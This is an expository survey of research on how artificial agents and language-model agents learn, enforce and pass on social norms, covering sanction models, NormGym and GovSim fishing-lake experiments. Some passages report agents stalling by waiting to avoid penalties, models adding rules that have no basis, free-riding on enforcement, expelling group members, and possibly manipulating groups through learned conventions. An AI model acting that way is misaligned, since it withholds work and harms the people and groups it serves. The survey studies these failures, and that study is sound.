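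Imposing large fines rarely could save a group effort, but it works less well on learning agents than the formula suggests, because they learn from the fines they actually receive. With a fine of 20 and a probability of 10%, the average penalty for defecting is 2, while defecting saves 1. Yet about 35% of agents that defect ten times in a row are never fined, so their experience so far favours defection.

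### Who pays for the fine

Imposing a fine usually costs the punisher something too. Suppose it costs 1, and a group of 100 agents is paired at random each round. J keeps defecting, and one fine from K would make it cooperate from the next round on. With γ = 0.9, J's cooperation is worth 18 to the whole group, more than the 5 that the fine costs J and K together. But K is J's partner in only one round in 99 on average, so K's own benefit from that cooperation is about 0.27. K therefore loses 0.73 overall by fining J, but would gain 0.27 if another agent did it.

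K therefore does best as a second-order free-rider. If enough agents do the same, the probability of a fine drops below 1/4 and defecting again gives the higher payoff. Punishers lose payoff only when somebody breaks the norm, so the temptation to free-ride is strongest while a norm is new and often broken, and weakest once it is well established.

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread. When punishing was costly, the ability to punish defectors did not always establish a norm. One of his remedies was a metanorm, a willingness to punish those who fail to punish defectors. If K can be fined 4 for ignoring J's defection, K does better to punish J once the probability of that fine exceeds about 18% (0.73/4). A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results, but not his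 speculation that the two kinds of punishment have to be linked. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that metanorms vary substantially between human societies, which suggests that people learn them.

Punishing non-punishers also leaves the punisher worse off, so it needs an incentive of its own, but each further level of punishment is needed less often. If 5% of acts are defections and observers ignore 5% of those, only one act in 400 calls for punishing a non-punisher. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd have suggested that a slight tendency to punish what others punish could then be enough to sustain the system.

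Agents could also share the cost. If four agents split K's cost, each pays 0.25 and gains 0.27, so the fine is barely worthwhile for each, provided that it goes ahead only if all four join in. Boyd and others have modelled punishers that signal their presence and act only when enough others have signalled. Alternatively, the group could let K keep the 4 it takes from J. Punishing would then be profitable, but so would fining innocent agents, so the group would need a way to prevent that.

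In laboratory games run by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants paid to punish free-riders, and average cooperation rose when they interacted repeatedly. Designers of learning agents have mostly followed this example by building in a motive to punish.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that work out what their group punishes and then join in. The agents keep their rewards and policies private, which would suit the delivery companies mentioned earlier. They share only a public record of sanctions, comparable to a database of one-star reviews. The method, called the Classifier Norm Model, has five parts:

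1. Agents can zap one another with a beam. Each time an agent has another in range, the record stores what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. This is a neural network that takes an image of the scene and estimates the probability Ψ that an agent in that position would fire.
3. An agent gets an extra reward α if it zaps someone when its classifier puts Ψ at 1/2 or more, and a penalty β if it does so when Ψ is lower. Holding fire brings neither.
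4. The agent learns its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning from the game's rewards plus this extra reward. It therefore learns to punish what the group punishes, and also to avoid being zapped.
5. After a set number of steps, the classifier stops learning, while the policy continues to adapt.

The classifier learns by reducing its average error on the record, measured as −z log Ψ − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ), where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. If Ψ was 0.8, the error is 0.22 if the agent fired and 1.61 if it did not.

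The agents start with no idea of right and wrong. At first they zap at random or to drive a rival away from food. If these zaps fall slightly more often on one kind of behaviour, the classifiers learn the pattern. The extra reward then strengthens the pattern, which makes it even easier to predict. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

They tested the method in two games that combine a social dilemma with a coordination problem. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can replant any berry in another colour. Berries of each colour grow faster the more there are of that colour, so the group does best when the whole field is one colour. Half the agents get a reward of 2 from a red berry and 1 from any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent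 takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey once it eats, so the others can recognise a free-rider. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of them.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in the first game and 10 in the second, each from a different random start (a "seed"). In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better than ordinary learners and earned more in total, even after counting the harm done by zapping. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average. Agents with classifiers zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. Free-riders and agents that planted the wrong colour were now more likely to be zapped than those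 that planted the leading one.

### The field that nobody wanted

Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who plant nothing, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the group then enforces it. An agent that switches to red risks being zapped and can do little by itself to change the field.

The game's growth rule gives an idea of what this costs. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field divided equally among three. Suppose that each berry goes to a random agent, and that the mixed field produces one berry per unit of time:

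| Field | Berries | Average reward per berry | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The blue norm is a third worse than the red or green one but still more than twice as good as no agreement. A designer who compared the group only with ordinary learners would consider the blue norm a success.

### What the method depends on

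Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one part at a time in the cleaning game, with ten seeds for each change.

- **Classifiers that never stop learning.** The group's reward rose sharply at first, then quickly fell. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Agents may have gone on zapping cooperators by accident, until the classifiers learned to recommend it. Or, once free-riding had become rare, the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise it for lack of examples.
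- **Only sanctions that the agent saw itself.** Groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the full public record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples.
- **A weaker extra reward.** The researchers reduced α from 1 and β from 2 to 0.9 each. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could now profit from a zap that the group disapproved of if it won an apple that way. The group's reward fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

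The first result is the most troublesome in practice. The designer has to stop the classifiers at the right moment, and afterwards the extra reward keeps reinforcing whatever norm the group had by then. If that norm is blue, or if circumstances later change, the group has no easy way to revise its judgement.

### Practice from a pointless rule

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, fixed the norms in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 each. One colour was poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, it reduced the value of every further berry to 1, and by then the agent had eaten so many other berries that it could hardly tell which one was to blame. The study compared three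 conditions:

| Condition | Forbidden berries | Populations trained |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | 15 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | 15 |

An agent that ate a forbidden berry was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. Zapping reduced the target's reward by 35 and the punisher's by 20, but a punisher that zapped a marked agent also received 35, for a net gain of 15. With these values, eating the harmless forbidden berry lowers an agent's expected reward once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

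Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it under either set of rules, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect, and the group ended up better off even counting the losses from punishment. Groups with the silly rule earned the most during the middle part of training. Agents had to learn to punish before anyone had a reason to obey, and the second forbidden berry gave them more violations to practise on. Punishing is the same skill whichever rule is broken, while obeying requires learning to recognise each forbidden berry.

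Köster and colleagues checked this by switching learning off and placing each agent alone in a room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong under the important rule (−0.79) but weaker under the silly rule (−0.39), where it could have arisen by chance.

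The advantage was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and the advantage was statistically significant in three of them, or two after correcting for multiple comparisons. The game was also not a social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it. The rule helped agents discover what was good for them, which is easier than getting them to give something up for others. The experiment also didn't compare the silly rule with other ways of practising, such as a training room full of marked agents, which might give the same benefit without forbidding anything harmless.

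### Paying for unpopular jobs

Some groups need their members to do different things, including jobs that bring no reward. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) placed 100 agents on a grid. Each agent repeatedly chose a role and learned which one brought the most reward. In one game, the roles were forager, hunter, cleaner and soldier. Hunting brought more reward than foraging, but only if enough neighbours hunted too. Cleaners removed waste and soldiers fended off attacks, but neither earned any reward directly. In the other game, agents could graze a pasture greedily or considerately, or work to make the grass grow faster.

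A norm in this model is a table that states how much an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. Sanctions only move reward between agents, so an agent with nothing cannot pay, and nobody can take from it. The program finds norms by trial and error:

1. Start with random numbers in the table.
2. Change a number, or add or delete a rule.
3. Let a group learn its roles under the new table.
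4. Keep the change if the group's average reward, minus a small charge for each rule, has gone up.

One run produced a two-rule norm for a settlement with a waste problem. Hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters can receive 4.8 per step for work that would otherwise earn it nothing.

In both games, groups with evolved norms came closest to the results of a program that assigned every role centrally. They did better than agents that learned from their neighbours' average reward, and far better than selfish agents, which all became foragers or greedy herders. But the search was unreliable in two of the five versions of the pasture game. With the charge for each rule in place, it found a norm that preserved the grass in only 4 of 30 runs of one version and 7 of 30 runs of the other.

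The agents cannot refuse to sanction because the table determines when they do it, so second-order free-riding cannot occur. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming that a metanorm already makes everybody do their part. They also select norms by the whole group's reward, as Wang and colleagues did with their shared reward networks. They therefore assume that groups with better norms replace those with worse ones.

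### Norms that take account of the worst off

An internal penalty can partly replace a fine. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2022) presents Cha, a framework in which agents develop norms for situations such as two cars approaching a junction. When an agent foresees a conflict that none of its norms covers, it creates a neutral rule that permits it to go in that situation. It then tries both going and waiting, observes what the other agent does, and updates its estimate of the reward from each choice. As one choice proves better, the permission becomes an obligation or a prohibition. Agents pass their estimates on to newcomers with the same goals, so the norms outlast the agents that formed them.

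Such a norm can prevent collisions and still be unfair. If the main road always has priority and traffic is heavy, a car on the side road may wait indefinitely. Cha therefore adds a form of the guilt described earlier. An agent i subtracts

βᵢ · max(fⱼ − fᵢ − h, 0)

from its utility, where f is the total cost each agent has borne so far and h is the difference it tolerates. If A has waited 2 steps and B 10, with h = 3 and β = 0.5, then A's guilt is 2.5. A can learn to give way when guilt outweighs the benefit of going first. Mashyekhi and colleagues switch guilt on only after the ordinary norms have settled, because otherwise the system might never stabilise.

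They report that Cha can improve both the total outcome in simulated traffic and its fairness, which they judge by the worst-off agent's outcome. However, the agents must know one another's costs and report their experience truthfully. A driver that exaggerated its waiting time would get priority more often. Junctions are also a favourable case because nobody gains from a collision, so guilt only has to make agents wait a little longer than the norm requires.

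### The same fine can enforce anything

The condition for deterrence, that the fine times its probability must exceed c, does not include the benefit b. A fine of 4 with a probability above 1/4 makes agents give up 1 per round for an act that gives others 3. It works just as well if the act gives others nothing, or if it takes 3 from them, so that the group loses 4 every time somebody obeys. As Boyd and Peter Richerson put it in the title of a 1992 paper, punishment allows the evolution of "cooperation (or anything else)".

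Harmful norms are hard to abandon for the same reason that good ones are stable. Suppose ten agents enforce a bad norm and together catch 60% of those who break it. If one agent stops enforcing it, the rest still catch 54%, and agents still do better by following the norm. Six have to stop before the share caught drops below 25%, where breaking the norm becomes the better choice. Leibo and colleagues note that deliberate collective action can change a norm. A metanorm makes this harder, because each of the six risks a fine for stopping. Maintaining even a good norm takes effort, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out.

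A designer who can measure the group's welfare can test norms before using them, as Yaman and colleagues did. Their search also penalizes each additional rule, which removes useless ones. In a version of the pasture game where nothing could save the grass, the search ended with no rules. The designer can also train many groups and reject those that settle on something like blue berries. Since the Classifier Norm Model amplifies early accidents, including a few agents that sanction in the desired way from the start would probably also help, though the experiments did not test this.

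*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Algithami, 2025) describes a framework for monitoring a system while it runs. The designer states what counts as a violation, such as inequality above a certain level. The software keeps a tamper-evident log of interactions and looks for lasting changes in behaviour. It then estimates which agents contributed most, and changes their rewards, modifies their policies or limits their communication. In simulations, the framework reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96% of 324 settings, with almost no loss of total reward. But the median reduction was only 11.9%, which would lower a harmful share of 20% to about 17.6%. The effects on inequality were mixed. A theorem guarantees only that the harmful share will stay below 100% if the penalty from interventions exceeds what an adversary can gain. The software also looks only for violations that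 the designer has defined.

### The motive to punish

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how punishment arises, because they gave their agents a large reward for it. The Classifier Norm Model also rewards agents for punishing in line with the group, though the agents discover for themselves what to punish. Köster and colleagues conjecture that if an agent were marked for ignoring a violation, the others would learn to punish this failure too. That would still not explain where the reward for punishing marked agents comes from.

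A designer who controls every agent can give them all the motive to sanction. Separate owners have a reason to leave it out, since an agent without it can spend its time eating berries while the others do the sanctioning. The Classifier Norm Model does not penalise an agent that never fires. The public record includes the times each agent chose not to fire, so a group could in principle identify the shirkers. But the model's classifiers classify single images, and they would have to take an agent's past behaviour into account for the group to sanction shirking.

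## Learning the norms of an existing group

An agent that joins an established group has to work out the group's unwritten norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on its first day in a care home. It must find out where it can walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. The robot needs to learn these norms, but it need not know whether they arose through sanctions or in some other way.

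In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the necessary ability normative competence. An agent is normatively competent if it can detect sanctions, work out which behaviour each one was for, and adjust its own behaviour accordingly. They also want AI agents to help enforce norms. They describe two signs that a group without written rules disapproves of an act: members punish the act, or they reliably avoid it even though it would benefit them.

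A test of whether a language model can learn a group's norms has to use norms the model didn't already learn in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. Pretraining data includes a great deal about queues, so a model that queues properly may just be reproducing it. Researchers therefore use arbitrary norms, such as a queue that must zigzag away from the counter. But these tests also prevent models from using background knowledge that would legitimately help in a real group, as when a newcomer to a care home guesses that residents dislike noise. Models may therefore do better with ordinary norms than the tests suggest.

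### Inferring a rule from behaviour

An observer who sees a hungry agent walk past an apple can infer that the agent may be following a rule. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposed that people infer norms in this way, and its model predicted people's inferences well. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applied the idea to a learning agent.

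The agent starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 0.05. Some are prohibitions, such as "do not take apples from another agent's land". Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each time another agent acts, the learner calculates what every available action would have been worth to that agent if a given rule were in force, counting a breach as a cost. It assumes that the agent chooses an action of value Q with a probability proportional to e^Q, so better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

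new belief in a rule ∝ probability of the observed action under that rule × old belief

Suppose that exactly one of two rules is in force. The property rule forbids taking apples from a neighbour's land, and the conservation rule forbids taking apples where few others grow. The learner sees an agent walk past an apple on a neighbour's land, in the middle of a thick patch. The numbers here are invented:

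| | Property rule | Conservation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of walking past under this rule | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Belief after | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Two more observations of the same kind raise the belief in the property rule to 0.96. If an agent then takes such an apple, the belief falls to 0.79, because taking it has a probability of 0.1 under the property rule and 0.7 under the conservation rule. An apple on a neighbour's land in a thin patch would not help to tell the rules apart, because both forbid taking it.

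With 68 candidate rules there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets of rules, far too many to compare, so the learner judges separately whether each rule is in force. If the probabilities of walking past are again 0.9 and 0.3, six observations of someone walking past raise its belief in the rule from 0.05 to above 0.95, the threshold at which it starts to comply. The learner also assumes that everyone follows the same rules, so it can combine its observations of all the members.

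### Learning too many rules

Oldenburg and Tan placed one learner among three experienced agents that practised five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions. But the learner had a large advantage, because it began with a reasonably accurate model of its environment and a list of possible rules that included the right ones.

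The learner did poorly with a rule that farmers must pay cleaners. To pay, a farmer had to chase its cleaner around the map, and often failed. The learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4, because it did not distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that does not exist.

More often the learner accepted rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the active norms, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were active, which means roughly four correct rules and nine false ones. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted, a level it never reached because the cleaners kept cleaning it. Others were near-copies of true rules with a different pollution threshold. As the learner observed more, it found more of the true norms but also accepted more false ones.

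A newcomer must also infer whom a norm covers. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw samples of people from unfamiliar groups breaking an unfamiliar rule. The participants used both the pattern of violations and what they already knew about social categories to judge which groups the rule applied to.

### Passing a norm to the next generation

A newcomer that infers a norm and follows it gives the next newcomer evidence of that norm. In principle, the norm can therefore outlast everyone who first practised it. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents of different ages, three of which knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent died, a novice replaced it.

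A prohibition on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Everyone obeys a general prohibition, so a novice could learn it from five others, but only one other agent could demonstrate an obligation tied to a role. The agents also chose again every ten steps which rules to follow, with probabilities that matched their beliefs. If an agent gives the cleaning duty a probability of 0.8 and the work spans two of these choices, the agent finishes the work only 64% of the time. Novices then see less cleaning, which weakens their belief in the duty.

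The agents in these experiments complied without anyone sanctioning them, because the researchers had given them an internal penalty for breaking any rule they believed in. Oldenburg and Tan argue that designers can often build machines with a motive to comply. But if the agents' owners have competing interests, an agent without this motive could learn the norms just as well and break them whenever that benefited it.

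### A test with hidden norms

NormGym tests whether language models can learn norms from interaction. The newcomer moves about a small grid that represents a place such as a café, among other agents that follow a hidden norm. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
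| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must form a staircase to the right |
| Allocation | 11 | Each social group must use its own door |

Agents can break the norm, but one that does loses 20 points and is marked with a red cross for one step. Each of the two goals is worth 10 points, so one breach cancels the reward for both. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, during which at least one other agent ignores it and is punished. At every step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. It is then tested in the same layout and a new one, using its final written belief without further revision. The shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a breach.

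| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the familiar layout, so its difficulty was with the norms rather than with navigation. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, which suggests that it could follow most of the norms but often failed to discover them. The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does, because Li and colleagues counted only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms.

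A standard deep reinforcement learner did badly even with a million training steps on each norm. Without penalties, one version completed every goal in the familiar layout but usually broke the norm. With penalties, it completed only 10.7% of its goals and spent more than half its steps waiting, apparently because it had learned that waiting was a safe way to avoid penalties.

### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

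The stronger models' beliefs improved rapidly in the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept breaking the norm. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without being punished, yet it changed its mind only when it was punished itself. Even if the group punished only one breach in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished breaches would be about one in 80 million, so a Bayesian learner would have abandoned the rule much earlier.

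The models also added rules of their own. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm, and another 29% merely restated the task instructions. Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, which were of the same four kinds:

| Training task | Joint success |
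|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choose a permitted move | 2.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a move and judge others' moves | 13.7% |

The best result was seven successes in 51 tests (13.7%). The model had improved considerably at the training tasks. For example, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

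### A norm for joining a debate

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a less explicit sanction. Two language models debate difficult multiple-choice questions while following a hidden norm about how to write. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, can improve its answers by reading their reasoning. The two models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer begins by watching and gradually participates more. The 48 norms include using a smiley, beginning with the invented word "gramblix", and replacing "and" with "drendal".

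A newcomer that kept a record of its last ten debates rarely learned the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using a Claude Sonnet model instead did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added one of four modules, each of which uses a language model to edit the newcomer's draft before it goes out:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule.
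- **Infer + Edit** states a rule based on those messages, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the norm with the newcomer's messages that drew a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the norm and how it enforces it.

All four helped, but unreliably. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. With Infer + Edit, the rate ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model inside the module. Inserting a symbol was easy, while using a word an exact number of times was hard. One model followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

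Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomer needs a component designed for norms. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the memory-only newcomer's instructions did not mention a hidden rule. It was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage, whereas the modules' instructions were to match the others' messages or look for their norm. Part of the improvement may have come from being told what to look for.

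### Copying habits along with the norm

The other agents in a debate can also have personal habits that nobody enforces. In one example, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, while individual agents also tended to use a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The newcomer's module inferred that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a module followed the norm, the more habits it copied. The two modules designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat less.

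If one agent uses a star, another does not, and both still get answers, the star cannot be a requirement. Children often copy pointless actions too, because they take them for norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers copied less when copying had a downside. To test whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer's best strategy was to drop the sonnet and keep following the norm, but its accuracy and compliance both fell sharply in nearly every version. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the modules, both fell by more than half.

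GPT-5.6 Sol was less easily misled in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the actual rule about a door. The two studies used different models and different kinds of sanction, and these differences could explain the results. For example, a red cross appears immediately after the offending move, whereas a refusal to answer could be about anything in the message.

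### What the tests leave out

**Unreliable sanctions.** In both tests, the group punishes every breach and never punishes an innocent act. If it instead punished 60% of breaches and 5% of innocent acts, a single sanction would multiply the odds that a rule exists by 12, so one mistaken sanction could create a strong false belief. Each unpunished act of the same kind would multiply the odds by 0.42, and five of them would cut the odds to about 1/76 of what they were. A newcomer that ignored unpunished acts, as the models in NormGym mostly did, would keep the false belief.

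**Changing norms.** None of the tests changed a norm partway through. The early plateau in NormGym suggests that models would be slow to adapt to a change. The Bayesian learner would be slow too, because it gives old and new observations equal weight. After 20 observations that each triple the odds that a rule holds, it needs 20 equally strong observations against the rule to return to its starting belief. Giving older observations less weight would help it adapt faster, but would also make it more likely to forget duties that it rarely sees anyone perform.

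**Judging the norm itself.** A newcomer that copies a harmful norm helps sustain it. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, consider Bayesian norm learning a promising start, but want agents that can also reason about what a norm is for. Their example of an agent without this ability is an AI moderator that applies a ban on slurs even to minority users who are reclaiming the words. How to build such reasoning reliably remains an open question. Wynn and colleagues add that an agent skilled at picking up unspoken conventions could use them to deceive or manipulate a group.

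**Enforcement by the newcomer.** Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to help enforce norms, but the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, and the newcomer in the debates cannot refuse to share its reasoning. An agent with a perfect score on either test could therefore be a second-order free-rider, which follows the norm but leaves enforcement to others. One such agent does little harm, but if newcomers like it gradually replace the members who enforce the norm, fines become too rare to deter defection.

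## Groups of language model agents

Language models bring habits from human text to a group. Researchers can retrain them by reinforcement learning in a social dilemma, as they train the learners in Gathering and Cleanup, but in most group experiments the models' parameters stay fixed. An agent can then learn from the group only through the text it receives, such as the conversation so far, its own notes or a report of how the others fared. These agents can also propose a norm in words and vote on it, instead of inferring one from who punishes whom.

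### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons in a month, the 50 that are left grow back to 100. If each takes 12 every month, they empty the lake in the third month. A group survives if the lake lasts 12 months. Two other versions, one with pasture and one with clean river water, use the same arithmetic.

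Of the fifteen models in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 and GPT-4 in one, while most of the smaller models never survived. Groups that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons per agent, whereas a year of restraint would have given each agent 120. Even a selfish agent does badly in such a group, so these failures look more like poor foresight than successful exploitation. When Piatti and colleagues tested the models individually, none chose a sustainable catch more than about 30% of the time, and those that did better on this test lasted longer in groups. Discussion helped make up for this weakness, and overuse of the resource rose by 22% without it.

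The researchers also tried a form of moral reasoning called universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which the weaker models often failed to work out, so the improvement may have come as much from having that number as from the moral reasoning.

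Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), groups of five copies of Qwen3-32B survived the full year in all five runs, while groups of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, collapsed about half the time. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version where each agent also needs 7 units of fish a month to stay alive. The lake lasted the year in 72.5% of 40 runs, but it lasted without anyone starving in only 52.5% of them.

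### Writing laws for the lake

Rehm then let the agents make laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, software tests it, and the group votes. If the law passes, the program runs every month and can cap catches, move fish between accounts or expel a member. With these powers, 75% of groups survived without starvation, although the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

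The laws helped very little when food ran short. In the hardest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which sustains a catch of 28 a month. Each agent needs 7 a month, so the lake could feed four of the five agents. Only one run in 40 ended without starvation. In 17% of proposed laws, the preview named a member to be expelled, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. In a controlled test with one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the member to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in some future crisis.

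A shared reserve of 100 units raised the proportion of groups that survived without starvation to 27.5%, as did letting the models reason longer before they proposed and voted. The study does not count expulsion as starvation, so a group could expel members and still count as successful. All eleven successful groups with longer reasoning expelled at least one member, while ten of the eleven with the reserve kept all five.

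### Norms without a payoff table

A model told the rules of GovSim may recognise a textbook problem. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, therefore did not tell their agents how actions led to payoffs. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, sees its catch, and has to eat a fixed amount. It also sees what a few others did and how well they fared, and may give up some of its payoff to punish one of them. At the end of the round, each agent proposes a norm in a sentence or two. The group votes, and every agent receives the winning text for the next round, but only the agents' own punishments enforce it.

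The design comes from theories of cultural evolution, in which people copy those who do well. Gupta and colleagues first simulated this with simple rule-following agents. Each agent compares itself with a random peer and copies the peer's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δd)), where d is how much more the peer has earned and δ sets how strongly that difference affects the probability. With δ = 1, an agent copies a peer that is 2 ahead 88% of the time and one that is 2 behind 12% of the time. The language models instead read about their peers' results and interpret them without a fixed rule for copying.

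The researchers gave each agent an altruistic or selfish starting attitude, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They tested seven models in runs of up to 50 rounds, ending a run early if the lake collapsed or an agent starved.

| | Fish grow back slowly | Fish grow back quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Lasted longer with an altruistic start | Often reached round 50, especially with a selfish start |
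| **GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4** | Lasted longer with an altruistic start | Lasted about 30 rounds with either start |
| **Smaller models** | Collapsed early with either start | Often lasted longer with a selfish start, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved |

Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about peers, or both, for three of the models:

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
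|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and information about peers | about 23 (implied by the overall average) |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from voting. Information about peers can be harmful because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs out, and others may imitate it. However, the results differed greatly between models. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted an average of 16.7 rounds and groups of the other two models 32.3, so a shared rule helps little if the group keeps choosing a poor one.

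### Handing strategies down

Users often replace an agent that does badly with one modelled on its more successful rivals. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) simulate this over ten generations in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units each, and in each round one member of a pair can give some of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but donors see how their partner has behaved before. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game begins again.

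This kind of selection makes generosity risky. A donor that gives away 5 of its 10 units is left with 5, while the recipient has 20 and a much better chance of surviving. Generosity can spread only if agents give more to partners who have been generous.

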